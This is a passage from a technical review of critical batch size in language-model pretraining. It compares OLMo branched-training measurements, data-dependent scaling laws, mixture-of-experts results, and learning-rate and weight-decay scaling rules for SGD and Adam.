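The paper places the rapid growth "within the first 50k tokens", but this is almost certainly a mistake for 50,000 steps. Fifty thousand tokens would be about 12 documents, a small fraction of one batch, and the paper's appendix lists its checkpoints in steps. At the models' default batch sizes, 50,000 steps is about 105 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model and 210 billion for the larger one.

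"Near zero" also needs qualifying. Merrill and colleagues tested only batches of 64, 128 and 256 documents at the start of training. The smallest batch always passes the test because there is nothing smaller to compare it with, so the measured value could not have been below 64 documents, or 262,000 tokens. That is small compared with 17 million, but the true threshold could be much lower.

The noise scale was estimated by comparing single examples with batches of 64 and averaging over 4,096 batches. For both models, it was orders of magnitude below these thresholds. It rose in a similar way to the thresholds for the smaller model, but its path did not clearly match theirs for the 7-billion-parameter model.

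### How far to trust the plateau

Late in training, a model's loss falls by less than the 0.01 tolerance over the 2 billion tokens of the test, so a copy could learn nothing and still pass, as long as its loss did not rise. One of Merrill and colleagues' runs ended pretraining at a loss of 2.61 after 608 billion tokens. If its loss had been falling by 0.01 every 2 billion tokens, it would have been about 3.1 only 100 billion tokens earlier, which is far too steep a fall for that stage of training.

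At late checkpoints, then, the test mostly shows whether training recovers from the switch to a larger batch. It gives little evidence of whether the larger batch uses tokens as efficiently, which is what the critical batch size is supposed to measure. Aach and colleagues raise the related objection that the criterion is closer to a "maximum stable batch size", the largest batch that can still reach a given loss, however much extra data it needs.

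OpenAI's formula suggests the same. At a loss of 2.6, it gives a critical batch size of about 2 million tokens, an eighth of the plateau, even though a run at that batch size already uses twice the minimum number of tokens. Losses on different texts and with different tokenisers are not strictly comparable, but the formula's critical batch size doubles with each 13% fall in loss, so the losses would have to differ by about a third to explain the eightfold gap.

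The length of the test also matters, because changing the batch size makes the loss jump until the optimiser's running averages adapt, and a larger batch leaves fewer steps for it to recover. Two billion tokens provide 477 steps at 1,024 documents per batch, 119 at 4,096 and 60 at 8,192. If recovery takes about 100 steps, no batch above 20 million tokens can pass, however noisy the gradients have become. That would produce a plateau close to the observed one, so it might explain why the growth stopped, but it can't explain the earlier growth, when much smaller batches failed. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test could give higher estimates. Repeating the late measurements with 8 billion tokens per copy would show whether the plateau moves.

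The batch sizes tested were also widely spaced. At late checkpoints, the researchers tried multiples of 1,024 documents, from 1,024 to 8,192. They plotted the geometric mean of the largest batch that passed and the next size up, so a result near the plateau could be about 3,550 or 4,580 documents, but nothing in between. The critical batch size could therefore grow by a quarter and the change could easily go unnoticed.

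This matters most for the smaller model. Its last checkpoint, at step 450,000, corresponds to about 940 billion tokens at the default batch size. If the threshold had kept growing with the square root of the tokens processed, it would have risen from 4,096 documents to only about 5,600, one grid step higher. The 7-billion-parameter model provides stronger evidence because its last checkpoint came after 2 trillion tokens. From the same starting point, square-root growth would have raised its threshold to about 8,200 documents, near the top of the grid. The plateau is well below the largest batch tested, so the grid's upper limit did not cause it.

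Merrill and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the checkpoints by hand as the project developed and ran many more branches than they report. Because the choice of k can affect the result, they later kept only the branches that fitted a systematic grid.

Branched training also depends on the rule for adjusting the learning rate. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, used a similar procedure on a small language model trained with the Muon optimiser. Partway through training, they raised the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens and multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the increase. The loss became higher than that of a copy that kept the small batch. They then repeated the switch but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of roughly 85 million, where the loss curved most sharply. This removed between 35% and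 59.5% of the gap over the next 8% of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

Much of the damage in this experiment therefore came from applying one learning-rate rule to every direction. A batch that fails the branched test under the square-root rule may still be usable with a better rule. The experiment used a different optimiser and a much smaller model than OLMo, so it doesn't show how much a better rule would raise the OLMo thresholds.

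Finally, the method assumes that if a larger batch catches up within 2 billion tokens, its loss will continue to match that of the smaller batch. Merrill and colleagues call this assumption local recovery. Zhou and colleagues observed loss curves that cross, which shows that two batch sizes can have the same loss at one moment and different losses later. In their runs the larger batch was ahead after the crossing, so a short test would have underestimated it. But they used the same learning rate for every batch size, and a short test could instead overestimate the larger batch when the learning rate rises with batch size. The most direct check is a full training run that follows the measured thresholds. Merrill and colleagues did one with the 1-billion-parameter model, raising the batch to 4,096 documents, and its final loss was slightly lower than a small-batch run's.

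### Measurements from 2026

The *OpenGNS* dataset gives the best independent check on the growth phase. Its 178 language-model runs used 20 billion tokens each, with batches from 33,000 to 2.1 million tokens and several learning rates at each batch size. Aach and colleagues defined the critical batch size by a 20% overhead in steps. Both the critical batch size and the noise scale rose as the loss fell, reaching up to about a million tokens. The team trained each combination of settings only once, but the trend appears at all five model sizes.

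The noise scale was again lower than the critical batch size, though not by orders of magnitude. It remained lower when the researchers changed the permitted overhead to 10%, 30% or 50%. For the ImageNet and house-number classifiers of 2018, the noise scale had been higher than the critical batch size. It was also higher for the image classifier in *OpenGNS*, although that gap largely closed at a 50% overhead.

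Aach and colleagues suggest that word frequency may explain the difference. A few tokens are extremely common and most are rare, so the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, while the simple noise scale is based on the assumption that curvature is equal in all directions. McCandlish and colleagues had found an early hint of the same problem. For a model that learned to reproduce images of house numbers, the noise scale averaged 2 images and the critical batch size was 40, a gap they could not explain.

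A stricter definition of the critical batch size explains part of the disagreement with the OLMo results, but probably not all of it. Two orders of magnitude below 17 million tokens is 170,000, whereas Aach and colleagues measured final noise scales of 500,000 to 1 million tokens in well-tuned runs, after far less training. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about the noise scale itself. Different learning rates could explain this, since a higher temperature lowers the estimate, but neither group tested the other's models.

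The runs in *OpenGNS* end after 20 billion tokens, when OLMo's threshold was still rising quickly, so they cannot show whether the threshold levels off. Zhou and colleagues found that the optimal batch size keeps increasing as the loss falls, but their runs of 50 to 120 billion tokens are also too short to settle the question. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on the software behind the OLMo models, describes the plateau but relies on Merrill and colleagues for that finding. It treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

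The evidence for a plateau therefore comes from two models and one method, and it fits poorly with the finding that the critical batch size for a whole run grows roughly as the square root of the total data. Merrill and colleagues tried to reconcile the two by treating the whole-run figure as the average of the critical batch sizes at each point in the run. If those grew with the square root of the tokens processed, the average would be two-thirds of the final value and would follow the same law. If they stopped growing once they reached 17 million tokens, the average would level off too, and longer training would eventually stop allowing larger batches.

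## How the critical batch size scales with data and model size

Developers usually choose a batch size before a run begins, so they need to predict the critical batch size for the whole run from model size and the amount of data. In two large sets of experiments, published in 2024 and 2025, the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and hardly depended on the number of parameters. Neither set included runs close to the trillions of tokens that today's largest models use.

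### Separating data from model size

In compute-optimal training, model size and data grow together, so either could cause the critical batch size to rise. Zhang and colleagues separated their effects using language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on C4, a public collection of web text. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, with a batch size of 131,072 tokens, and recorded its final loss. They then counted the steps the same model needed to reach that loss with other batch sizes, up to 8.4 million tokens.

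The learning rate was a difficulty. A decaying schedule has to end at a known step, but the experiment was meant to find out how many steps each batch size needed. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the learning rate constant and tested an average of the parameters over recent steps:

new average = τ × old average + (1 − τ) × current parameters

where τ is slightly below 1. The averaging removes much of the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise suppress, and the run can continue until the averaged model reaches the target. In trials on the 151-million-parameter model, this method performed about as well as a cosine schedule, and better than warmup-stable-decay at large batch sizes.

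They ran three comparisons, all using the batch size that needs 20% more tokens than perfect scaling:

- When data grew in proportion to model size, the threshold grew as N^0.47.
- When every model trained on about 3 billion tokens, it grew only as N^0.087.
- When a 302-million-parameter model trained on 1.7 billion to 25 billion tokens, it grew as D^0.47.

A model ten times larger can therefore use a batch about three times larger if it trains on ten times the data, but only 22% larger if it trains on the same data. The exponent for data is the same whether or not the model grows too, which suggests that data causes nearly all of the increase. The critical batch size also changed little when the researchers lengthened the training sequences from 512 to 4,096 tokens, and it was similar whether they enlarged a model by adding layers or by widening them.

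The fixed-data comparison uses three billion tokens, which is compute-optimal for the 151-million-parameter model but only 2.5 tokens per parameter for the largest one. For large models, it therefore shows only that model size has little effect on the critical batch size early in training. The agreement between the first and third comparisons is the only evidence that this also holds for fully trained large models.

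### Two theoretical arguments

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for each result, the first of which concerns very wide networks. Under certain rules for setting the initial weights and learning rates, such as the maximal update parameterisation (µP), the course of training approaches a fixed limit as the layers widen. For any batch size, number of steps, learning-rate schedule and order of data, there is a width beyond which all networks reach nearly the same loss. If this holds at every batch size, the curve of steps against batch size also stops changing as width increases, and so does the critical batch size.

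The theorem makes the weak effect of model size plausible, but it doesn't predict that the effect would already be weak at 85 million parameters. It gives no figure for the width required, and the experiments didn't use µP.

For the effect of data, they analyse linear regression, where a model learns to predict a noisy number from a list of inputs. Training uses each example once, with a constant learning rate, and averages the parameters over all steps. Let T be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which measures how far training can move the parameters. Leaving out constant factors, the avoidable error is

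error = T^(−(b−1)/a) + T^(1/a) / D

The first term is bias, which remains because the parameters have not moved far enough from their starting point. The second is variance, which comes from fitting the noise in the examples. The exponent a describes how quickly the inputs' variance falls from the most important direction to the least important, and b describes how quickly the useful signal falls. The formula applies when b is between a and 2a + 1.

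More data reduces the variance, so training can afford to move further. The two terms balance at T = D^(a/b). Because the learning rate can't exceed a stability limit, training needs at least about D^(a/b) steps, and the largest batch that leaves room for that many is

B = D / D^(a/b) = D^(1 − a/b)

If b is twice a, both the number of steps and the critical batch size grow as the square root of the data. If b is smaller than a, bias dominates and every step is valuable, so the critical batch size stays at one example regardless of the amount of data.

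The paper's full result allows exponents above 1/2, although its informal summary puts the exponent below 1/2 when variance dominates. For example, the exponent is 0.57 when a = 1.5 and b = 3.5, and the upper limit over all permitted values is 2/3. The theory is therefore compatible with the measured 0.47, but it would also be compatible with 0.2 or 0.6.

### Measuring with a decaying learning rate

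Most developers lower the learning rate during training, so the second study, by Bergsma and colleagues, measured the threshold under a schedule that decays to zero. A run of this kind gives a representative loss only at its end. They trained each model at each batch size on several token budgets, then fitted a separate curve for every batch size:

final loss = E + k / D^β

Solving this for D gives the number of tokens needed to reach any chosen loss at a given batch size, so no run has to end at exactly that loss. Plotting tokens against steps for all the batch sizes gives the trade-off curve. Bcrit is the batch size on this curve at which training takes twice the minimum number of tokens.

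The models, of up to 3.3 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The resulting laws, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, are

Bcrit = 0.0471 × Dmin^0.462

Bopt = 0.0306 × D^0.383

When batch sizes are measured in tokens, the coefficients are 96.5 and 62.7. Doubling the data raises the critical batch size by 38% and the optimal batch size by 30%, so the gap between them slowly widens. For both batch sizes, runs with different model sizes fell near the same line.

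Bergsma and colleagues also compared the first law with an older result. In 2019, the developers of LAMB, an optimiser designed for large batches, trained the language model BERT on about 85 billion tokens and saw no speed-up when they doubled the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens. The Power Lines law puts the critical batch size for that much data at about 12 million tokens, roughly midway between the two. The match is only approximate, because the trade-off curve with that critical batch size still predicts 29% fewer steps from the doubling.

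### How well the two studies agree

Comparing the laws requires some care with units. Zhang and colleagues give their law as 22.91 × D^0.47, in sequences of 512 tokens, and say that D is in billions of tokens. Their own forecasts match the formula only if D is in millions. With everything in tokens, it becomes

20% threshold = 17.8 × D^0.47

Bergsma and colleagues used 22.91 as if both D and the result were in tokens, which makes the threshold 29% too high. The error is small only because the two unit conversions nearly cancel.

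The trade-off curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their five compute-optimal models allow a more direct comparison, because they give the critical batch size at the twofold threshold, the definition that Bergsma and colleagues use. The last column shows the critical batch size that the Power Lines law predicts from each curve's minimum number of tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | 20% threshold | Twofold threshold | Power Lines prediction |
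|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.38 million | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 0.49 million | 1.7 million | 2.3 million |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 0.71 million | 2.8 million | 3.1 million |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 0.97 million | 4.0 million | 4.0 million |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 1.3 million | 5.7 million | 5.8 million |

The agreement is good for the two largest models, considering that the two groups used different text, sequence lengths, learning-rate schedules and measurement methods. For the smallest models, the prediction is almost 50% too high.

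The exponents 0.47 and 0.462 describe different thresholds, so they agree less well than they seem to, although Bergsma and colleagues treat their closeness as evidence of a fundamental relationship. The assumed optimal batch size adds 157,000 tokens to every 20% threshold, which raises the threshold proportionally most for the smallest models and so flattens the trend. In the table, the 20% threshold grows with an exponent of 0.47 and the twofold threshold with one of about 0.62.

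Zhang and colleagues list separate laws for overheads of 10%, 20% and 50%, with exponents of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.44. These laws can't settle the matter, because at 6 billion tokens all three give nearly the same batch size, about 700,000 tokens. By contrast, their fitted curve for the 302-million-parameter model puts the 10% threshold at about 420,000 tokens and the 50% threshold at 1.6 million.

The Power Lines exponent of 0.462 is uncertain too, because it comes from a fit to only the smaller runs. When Bergsma and colleagues included all their runs and repeated the fit on random subsets, most of the exponents fell between 0.49 and 0.53. The evidence supports roughly square-root scaling, but the exponent's second decimal place is unreliable.

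### Why laws based on compute or loss break down

Earlier researchers predicted batch size from other quantities. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek fitted the optimal batch size, in tokens, to the training compute C in FLOPs:

Bopt = 0.292 × C^0.3271

Since C is roughly 6ND, a small model trained on a lot of data can use the same compute as a large model trained on little. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion each take 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. DeepSeek's law gives a recommended batch size of 4.9 million tokens for both. The Power Lines laws give an optimal batch size of 1.3 million tokens for the first and 3.2 million for the second, and critical batch sizes of 16 million and 47 million.

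A power law in compute can still predict the batch size if the ratio of data to parameters is fixed. With r tokens per parameter, C = 6D²/r, so compute determines D and a power law in one is also a power law in the other. On a log-log plot of batch size against compute, changing r shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. Bergsma and colleagues found that the optimal batch size formed a set of parallel lines when plotted against compute and a single line when plotted against data. DeepSeek's researchers had already noticed that the best settings varied slightly between models trained with equal compute.

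OpenAI's older law predicts the critical batch size from the loss, so it gives the same value for any two models that reach the same loss. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that a 150-million-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens and a 2.1-billion-parameter model trained on 4.2 billion both reach a loss of 2.6. The Power Lines law, by contrast, gives the smaller model a critical batch size about four times higher. However, the *OpenGNS* measurements favour OpenAI's view.

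If the Power Lines law is right, developers who want to finish training quickly can train smaller models on more data. A smaller model has shorter steps and, because it trains on more tokens, a higher critical batch size. In Bergsma and colleagues' large-batch runs, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter used less compute and less estimated time than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20. The time estimate assumes that time per step is proportional to model size. If engineers could split a larger model across more chips without lengthening its steps, large models trained on less data would finish sooner, though they would use more compute.

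### One law for steps, batch size and model size

Laws for the optimal batch size don't show how much a developer loses by choosing a different one. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, addresses this by replacing the usual data term in the loss with separate terms for batch size and steps:

loss = E + a₁/N^α + a₂/B^β + a₃/S^γ

For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch lowers the third term and raises the fourth, because fewer steps remain. The sum is lowest at

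Bopt = constant × D^(γ/(β+γ))

which does not depend on N. Schaipp fitted the seven parameters to 246 results that Li and colleagues had published in 2025, taking the best learning rate for each combination of model size, batch size and number of steps. The fit gives Bopt = 0.667 × D^0.566 in tokens. Li and colleagues had found 0.58 × D^0.571 from the same data by locating the best batch size for each token budget, so the agreement checks the method and not the underlying law.

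The three-term law needs less compute because it can also be fitted to runs with poor batch sizes. Li and colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours, partly because they needed a full range of batch sizes at every token budget to find each optimum. With two randomly chosen batch sizes per budget, or 28% of the runs, the three-term law still gave an exponent of 0.555, while the direct method's exponent fell to 0.21.

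The law can also give the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss. It reproduces the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, in which the curve of steps against batch size barely moves when the model grows but shifts markedly when the data grows. This match is weaker evidence for the law than it seems, because the formula has no term in which model size and batch size interact. But unlike the curve of McCandlish and colleagues, the law gives a realistic optimal batch size as well as diminishing returns from large batches.

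The formula is less reliable for predicting the loss itself. The fit to Li and colleagues' data gives E ≈ 0, which would mean that a perfect model could predict text with no error. Predicted losses were also wrong for the smallest and largest token budgets. The formula also implies that, below a certain batch size, no number of steps can reach the target loss. Zhou and colleagues derived a similar minimum batch size for a learning rate that doesn't adapt to the batch size, but Schaipp's data used the best learning rate for each run, so the minimum here may be an artifact of the formula.

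To measure how much compute a poorly chosen batch size wastes, Schaipp instead fitted a separate, simpler curve for each model and token budget. The batch sizes that wasted no more than 5% of the compute spanned about a factor of four, so a developer can miss the optimum by a factor of two in either direction without wasting much compute.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The critical-size laws above come from dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Many of the largest current models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many parallel subnetworks (the experts) and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If the router selects 8 of 256 experts for each token and spreads tokens evenly, each expert receives about 3% of the batch. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) argues that a very large batch is mainly a problem for the layers that all tokens share,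 because the experts still receive comparatively small batches.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, measured the effect on the optimal batch size. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained 1,800 models with the Muon optimiser, varying the share of experts that are active for each token, A, from 1 (a dense model) to 1/32. Their law, in tokens, is

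Bopt = 6.48 × D^0.518 × A^(−0.084)

A model with 1/32 of its experts active has an optimal batch size about a third larger than a dense model's. The researchers attribute this to noisier gradients, since each expert averages over fewer tokens. If the experts alone determined the optimum, the batch would have to grow 32-fold to give each expert as many tokens as a dense layer receives. The much smaller increase suggests that the shared layers largely determine the optimal batch size.

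They tested the law on a model with 12 billion total parameters, 324 million of them active, trained on 159 billion tokens. It predicted an optimal batch of 5.8 million tokens. The laws of DeepSeek and of Li and colleagues gave about 1.5 million and led to losses 0.7% and 0.9% higher. Those laws also gave different learning rates, so batch size may not explain the whole difference in loss.

Little of the gap was due to sparsity. When Tian and colleagues refitted Li and colleagues' formula to their own runs, without adding a term for the share of active experts, it predicted 5.1 million tokens and a loss only 0.1% higher. In cross-validation, including sparsity improved the batch-size predictions only slightly. The optimiser, architecture, data and learning-rate schedule together seem to matter more, so a developer who applies a published law to a different training recipe could easily choose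 a batch several times too small.

These experiments concern the optimal batch size. They don't show how quickly a mixture-of-experts model starts to waste tokens above that size, so it is unknown whether the model's critical batch size also follows the dense-model laws.

### Predictions for a trillion tokens and beyond

The table applies the laws to 1 trillion tokens and to 15 trillion, which is typical of a large modern run. All batch sizes are in tokens. DeepSeek's law also needs a model size, so it appears twice.

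| Law | Quantity | 1 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% threshold | 7.7 million | 28 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, converted | Twofold threshold | 38 million | 138 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Twofold threshold | 34 million | 118 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal batch size | 2.5 million | 7.0 million |
| Schaipp | Optimal batch size | 4.1 million | 19 million |
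| Tian and colleagues, dense | Optimal batch size | 11 million | 43 million |
| Tian and colleagues, 1/32 active | Optimal batch size | 14 million | 58 million |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | Optimal batch size | 7.3 million | 18 million |
| DeepSeek, 70 billion parameters | Optimal batch size | 16 million | 38 million |

On the same definition, the two laws for critical batch size differ by less than 20% even at 15 trillion training tokens. This agreement makes them look more certain than they are, because the converted figures depend on the order of the calculation. They come from extrapolating the batch size at the 20% threshold and then changing the definition. Changing the definition first, then extrapolating with the exponent of 0.62 from the five compute-optimal models, gives a critical batch size of 60 million tokens at 1 trillion training tokens and about 320 million at 15 trillion.

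The Power Lines figures also use the stated number of tokens as Dmin, the minimum needed to reach the target loss. A run at the critical batch size processes twice that many. If 15 trillion is instead the total number of tokens processed, Dmin is 7.5 trillion and the critical batch size falls from 118 million to 86 million tokens.

Estimates for runs of 1 trillion and 15 trillion tokens extrapolate far beyond the measured data. Zhang and colleagues' largest runs at the compute-optimal ratio used about 25 billion tokens, so these targets are 40 and 600 times larger. Bergsma and colleagues tested six or more batch sizes on up to 140 billion tokens, which reduces the gaps to 7 and 107 times. Schaipp's refits show that such extrapolations can depend heavily on which data are included. A direct fit to all of Li and colleagues' data predicts an optimal batch of 23 million tokens for a 15-trillion-token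 run, but leaving out the largest token budget for each model size lowers the prediction to 9 million.

The optimal batch sizes differ by a factor of about six at 15 trillion tokens, more than the factor of four within which the choice hardly matters. At 1 trillion tokens, Tian and colleagues' optimum for a dense model is above Zhang and colleagues' 20% threshold. Both laws could not hold for the same training recipe, because the threshold is by definition higher than the optimum. For a large run, published laws can suggest which batch sizes to test, but the choice should be based on smaller runs with the same optimiser and schedule.

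### Square-root growth and the plateau

The square-root laws conflict with the plateau of about 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured within the OLMo runs. If we treat the whole-run threshold as an average over the run, as they did, a power law with an exponent of 0.462 gives a threshold at the end of the run that is 1.46 times the average. The Power Lines law then implies a threshold of about 36 million tokens after 500 billion tokens of training and 68 million after 2 trillion. The second figure is four times the plateau and twice the largest batch that Merrill and colleagues tested.

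Different definitions could explain why the law's thresholds are higher than the measured ones. Under a 20% criterion, the law's thresholds would be one-fifth as large, about 7 million and 14 million tokens, and the larger is close to the plateau. But rescaling by a constant factor cannot explain why the law predicts that the threshold almost doubles between 500 billion and 2 trillion training tokens, while the measurements for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model stay roughly flat.

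One possible explanation is that the square-root laws compare separate runs, each with a learning-rate schedule or averaging period suited to its length, whereas the OLMo checkpoints come from single long runs. The original run of the 1-billion-parameter model lasted 4 trillion tokens, and the last checkpoint tested came less than a quarter of the way through, when a cosine schedule has barely lowered the learning rate. A high learning rate keeps the gradient noise scale down, so the threshold might level off early in the run and rise again as the learning rate falls. Neither group has tested this. Repeating the branched measurements near the end of the OLMo runs would show whether the threshold starts growing again. Training one model on a trillion tokens at several fixed batch sizes would test the square-root law directly.

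## Learning rate, weight decay and optimiser at large batch sizes

A larger batch usually gives worse results if the other training settings stay the same, even below the critical batch size. With a fixed token budget, a batch four times larger leaves a quarter as many updates. If each update is the same size as before, the parameters can move only about a quarter as far. The optimiser's running averages, which span a fixed number of steps, also cover four times as many tokens. The developer therefore has to make each update larger and average over fewer steps. The size of these changes depends on the optimiser, and published rules conflict.

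### The linear rule for plain gradient descent

You, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017), in *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks*, compare two small steps with one large step. Let g₁ and g₂ be the average gradients of two batches of equal size. Starting from parameters θ₀, two ordinary steps lead through θ₁ to

θ₂ = θ₀ − η g₁(θ₀) − η g₂(θ₁)

A single step on both batches combined, with learning rate η′, leads to

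θ′ = θ₀ − ½ η′ (g₁(θ₀) + g₂(θ₀))

If g₂ hardly changes between θ₀ and θ₁, the two end points match when η′ = 2η. Repeating the argument with k batches gives the linear scaling rule, which is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size.

The rule also preserves the total noise. Each update adds noise with variance η²Σ/B, so multiplying both η and B by k makes the noise variance of each update k times larger, but there are k times fewer updates. Some researchers argued instead for keeping the noise of each update constant, which requires the learning rate to grow with the square root of the batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* still uses this argument as a heuristic. For plain gradient descent, the argument leaves out the effect of making fewer updates.

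Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) popularised the linear rule in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*. At Facebook, they trained ResNet-50 in one hour on 256 GPUs with batches of 8,192 images. The original run took 29 hours on 8 GPUs with batches of 256 images. The faster run matched its accuracy but used about 10% more GPU-hours. The gradient changes too quickly at the start of training for the linear rule to hold, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data. Even with this warmup, accuracy fell rapidly when batches exceeded about 8,000 images.

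Yang You and colleagues found that AlexNet, an older image classifier, diverged before its learning rate reached the value that the linear rule required for a batch of 4,096 images. With the best learning rate they could find, its accuracy fell from about 58% at a batch size of 512 to 44.8% at 8,192. They traced the problem to differences between layers. In a variant of AlexNet, the ratio of a layer's weights to its gradient ranged from about 6 in the first layer to 1,345 in a later one, so a learning rate that suited one layer could destabilise another. Their optimiser, LARS, makes each layer's step proportional to the size of its weights. With LARS, AlexNet reached 58.2% accuracy at a batch size of 8,192, and ResNet-50 lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy at 32,000.

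LAMB, presented in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (2019), adjusts the step size for each layer and uses Adam's scaling of the update to each parameter. It cut BERT's pretraining time from three days to about 76 minutes, using batches of up to 65,536 sequences, or 8.4 million tokens in the short-sequence phase.

### Why Adam calls for a square-root rule

Adam divides by the square root of the average squared gradient. When noise dominates the gradient, this divisor is close to the noise's standard deviation, which is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the divisor, which doubles the useful part of each update at the same learning rate. A run with a quarter as many steps needs four times as much progress per step, so doubling the learning rate provides the remaining factor of two.

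Over S steps, the useful movement is proportional to SηG/σ and the accumulated noise variance to Sη². Since S falls as 1/B and σ as 1/√B, the movement and the variance both stay constant if η grows as √B.

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, made this precise by proving that, under certain conditions, Adam approximates a continuous random process. Two runs with different batch sizes approximate the same process if, when the batch grows by a factor κ,

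η′ = √κ η

1 − β₁′ = κ (1 − β₁)

1 − β₂′ = κ (1 − β₂)

ε′ = ε / √κ

The coefficients β₁ and β₂ set the length of Adam's two running averages, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rule changes β₁ and β₂ so that the averages cover the same number of examples as before, but this limits how far the batch size can grow. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, a 16-fold larger batch would need β₁′ = −0.6, and a running average can't use a negative coefficient. Replacing β by β^κ gives nearly the same values for small changes and keeps the coefficient positive.

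In tests by Malladi and colleagues, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images on a small image dataset changed performance by at most 3%. But the proof of the square-root rule assumes that noise is much larger than the gradient, which by definition requires a batch well below the gradient noise scale. In much larger batches, the divisor approaches the size of the gradient itself, and the updates stop growing with the batch. The learning rate would then have to rise linearly with batch size to cover the same distance, so the square-root rule is least justified for the largest batches.

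### Weight decay

With weight decay λ, AdamW's update is

new parameters = (1 − ηλ) × old parameters − η × Adam's scaled gradient

The final parameters are in effect a running average of past updates over about 1/(ηλ) steps, an observation by Wang and Aitchison. Bergsma and colleagues express the length of this average as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = B / (ηλD)

The paper's fitted law puts the best τ at about 0.22 for a run with 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the batch size doubles τ unless the learning rate η or the weight decay λ also doubles. The paper recommends adjusting the weight decay, because above a certain learning rate the loss spikes and training doesn't recover. In its 610-million-parameter model, the best weight decay grew linearly with batch size as the batch went from 129,000 to about 4.1 million tokens. Under that linear rule, a weight decay of 0.1 at 516,000 tokens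 becomes 0.8 at 4.1 million.

The table shows the final loss of that model at eight batch sizes. The default settings worked well at a moderate batch size.

| Batch size (tokens) | Default settings | Learning rate tuned | Weight decay tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 258,000 | 2.570 | 2.570 | 2.565 |
| 516,000 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 1.0 million | 2.573 | 2.571 | 2.570 |
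| 2.1 million | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
| 4.1 million | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 8.3 million | 2.755 | 2.754 | 2.733 |
| 16.5 million | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

Tuning the weight decay gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate in six of the eight cases, the same loss at 516,000 tokens and a higher loss at 4.1 million. The result at 4.1 million is odd, because tuning the learning rate lowered the loss by 0.024 there but by almost nothing at the batch sizes on either side. Most of the differences are small. By interpolation between the rows for 2 million tokens and above, tuning the weight decay allowed a batch about 10% larger at the same loss.

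The weight-decay rule and the square-root rule can be used together. Keeping τ constant only requires ηλ to grow in proportion to the batch size, so when the batch size grows by a factor of κ, a developer can multiply both η and λ by √κ. Raising only the learning rate by √κ causes problems, because τ then doubles when the batch size quadruples.

Dang and colleagues tested how to divide the increase between learning rate and weight decay. They tuned a small language model at 128,000 tokens per batch, then tried 216 combinations of scaling rules at four larger sizes, up to 2 million tokens. The model used Muon for its weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining parameters. Keeping the learning rate fixed and scaling Muon's weight decay linearly came closest to the results of full retuning. From 1 million tokens upwards, the rules the team derived from theory did worse than leaving every setting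 unchanged. The result reversed for an image classifier, where the square-root rule stayed within 0.006 of the retuned loss and the rule that worked best on text did no better than changing nothing. No single rule therefore seems safe to apply without testing it on the task.

### How the optimiser shifts the critical batch size

A simple model of training explains why some optimisers can use larger batches than others. In the noisy quadratic model, the loss is a bowl that curves by a different amount h in each direction, and each example's gradient carries noise of variance c. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, show that after t steps of plain gradient descent the expected loss in one direction is

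(1 − ηh)^(2t) × initial loss + (1 − (1 − ηh)^(2t)) × noise floor

noise floor = ηc / (2B(2 − ηh))

The first term shrinks as the parameters approach the minimum. The second approaches a floor that further training at the same settings cannot lower. A higher learning rate speeds up the descent but raises the floor, while a larger batch lowers the floor. When ηh is small, the floor depends only on η/B, so the linear rule, which scales η in proportion to B, leaves it unchanged. The rule stops working as η approaches 2/h in the steepest direction, beyond which training diverges.

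At that limit, the shallowest direction determines how many steps the run needs. If the steepest direction curves 10,000 times as much as the shallowest, even a noiseless run takes on the order of 10,000 steps. A preconditioner rescales the gradient to even out the curvature. One that divides by the square root of the curvature reduces the ratio from 10,000 to 100, which cuts the number of steps about a hundredfold. This preconditioner also amplifies noise in the shallow directions, which raises the floor.

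Preconditioning reduces Smin, the minimum number of steps, by a larger factor than Dmin, the minimum number of tokens, so the critical batch size, Dmin/Smin, rises. Momentum has a similar effect. At small batch sizes, momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 behaves like a learning rate ten times higher, so a developer could get the same result by raising the learning rate. Momentum helps only when the batch is large enough that stability, rather than noise, limits the learning rate.

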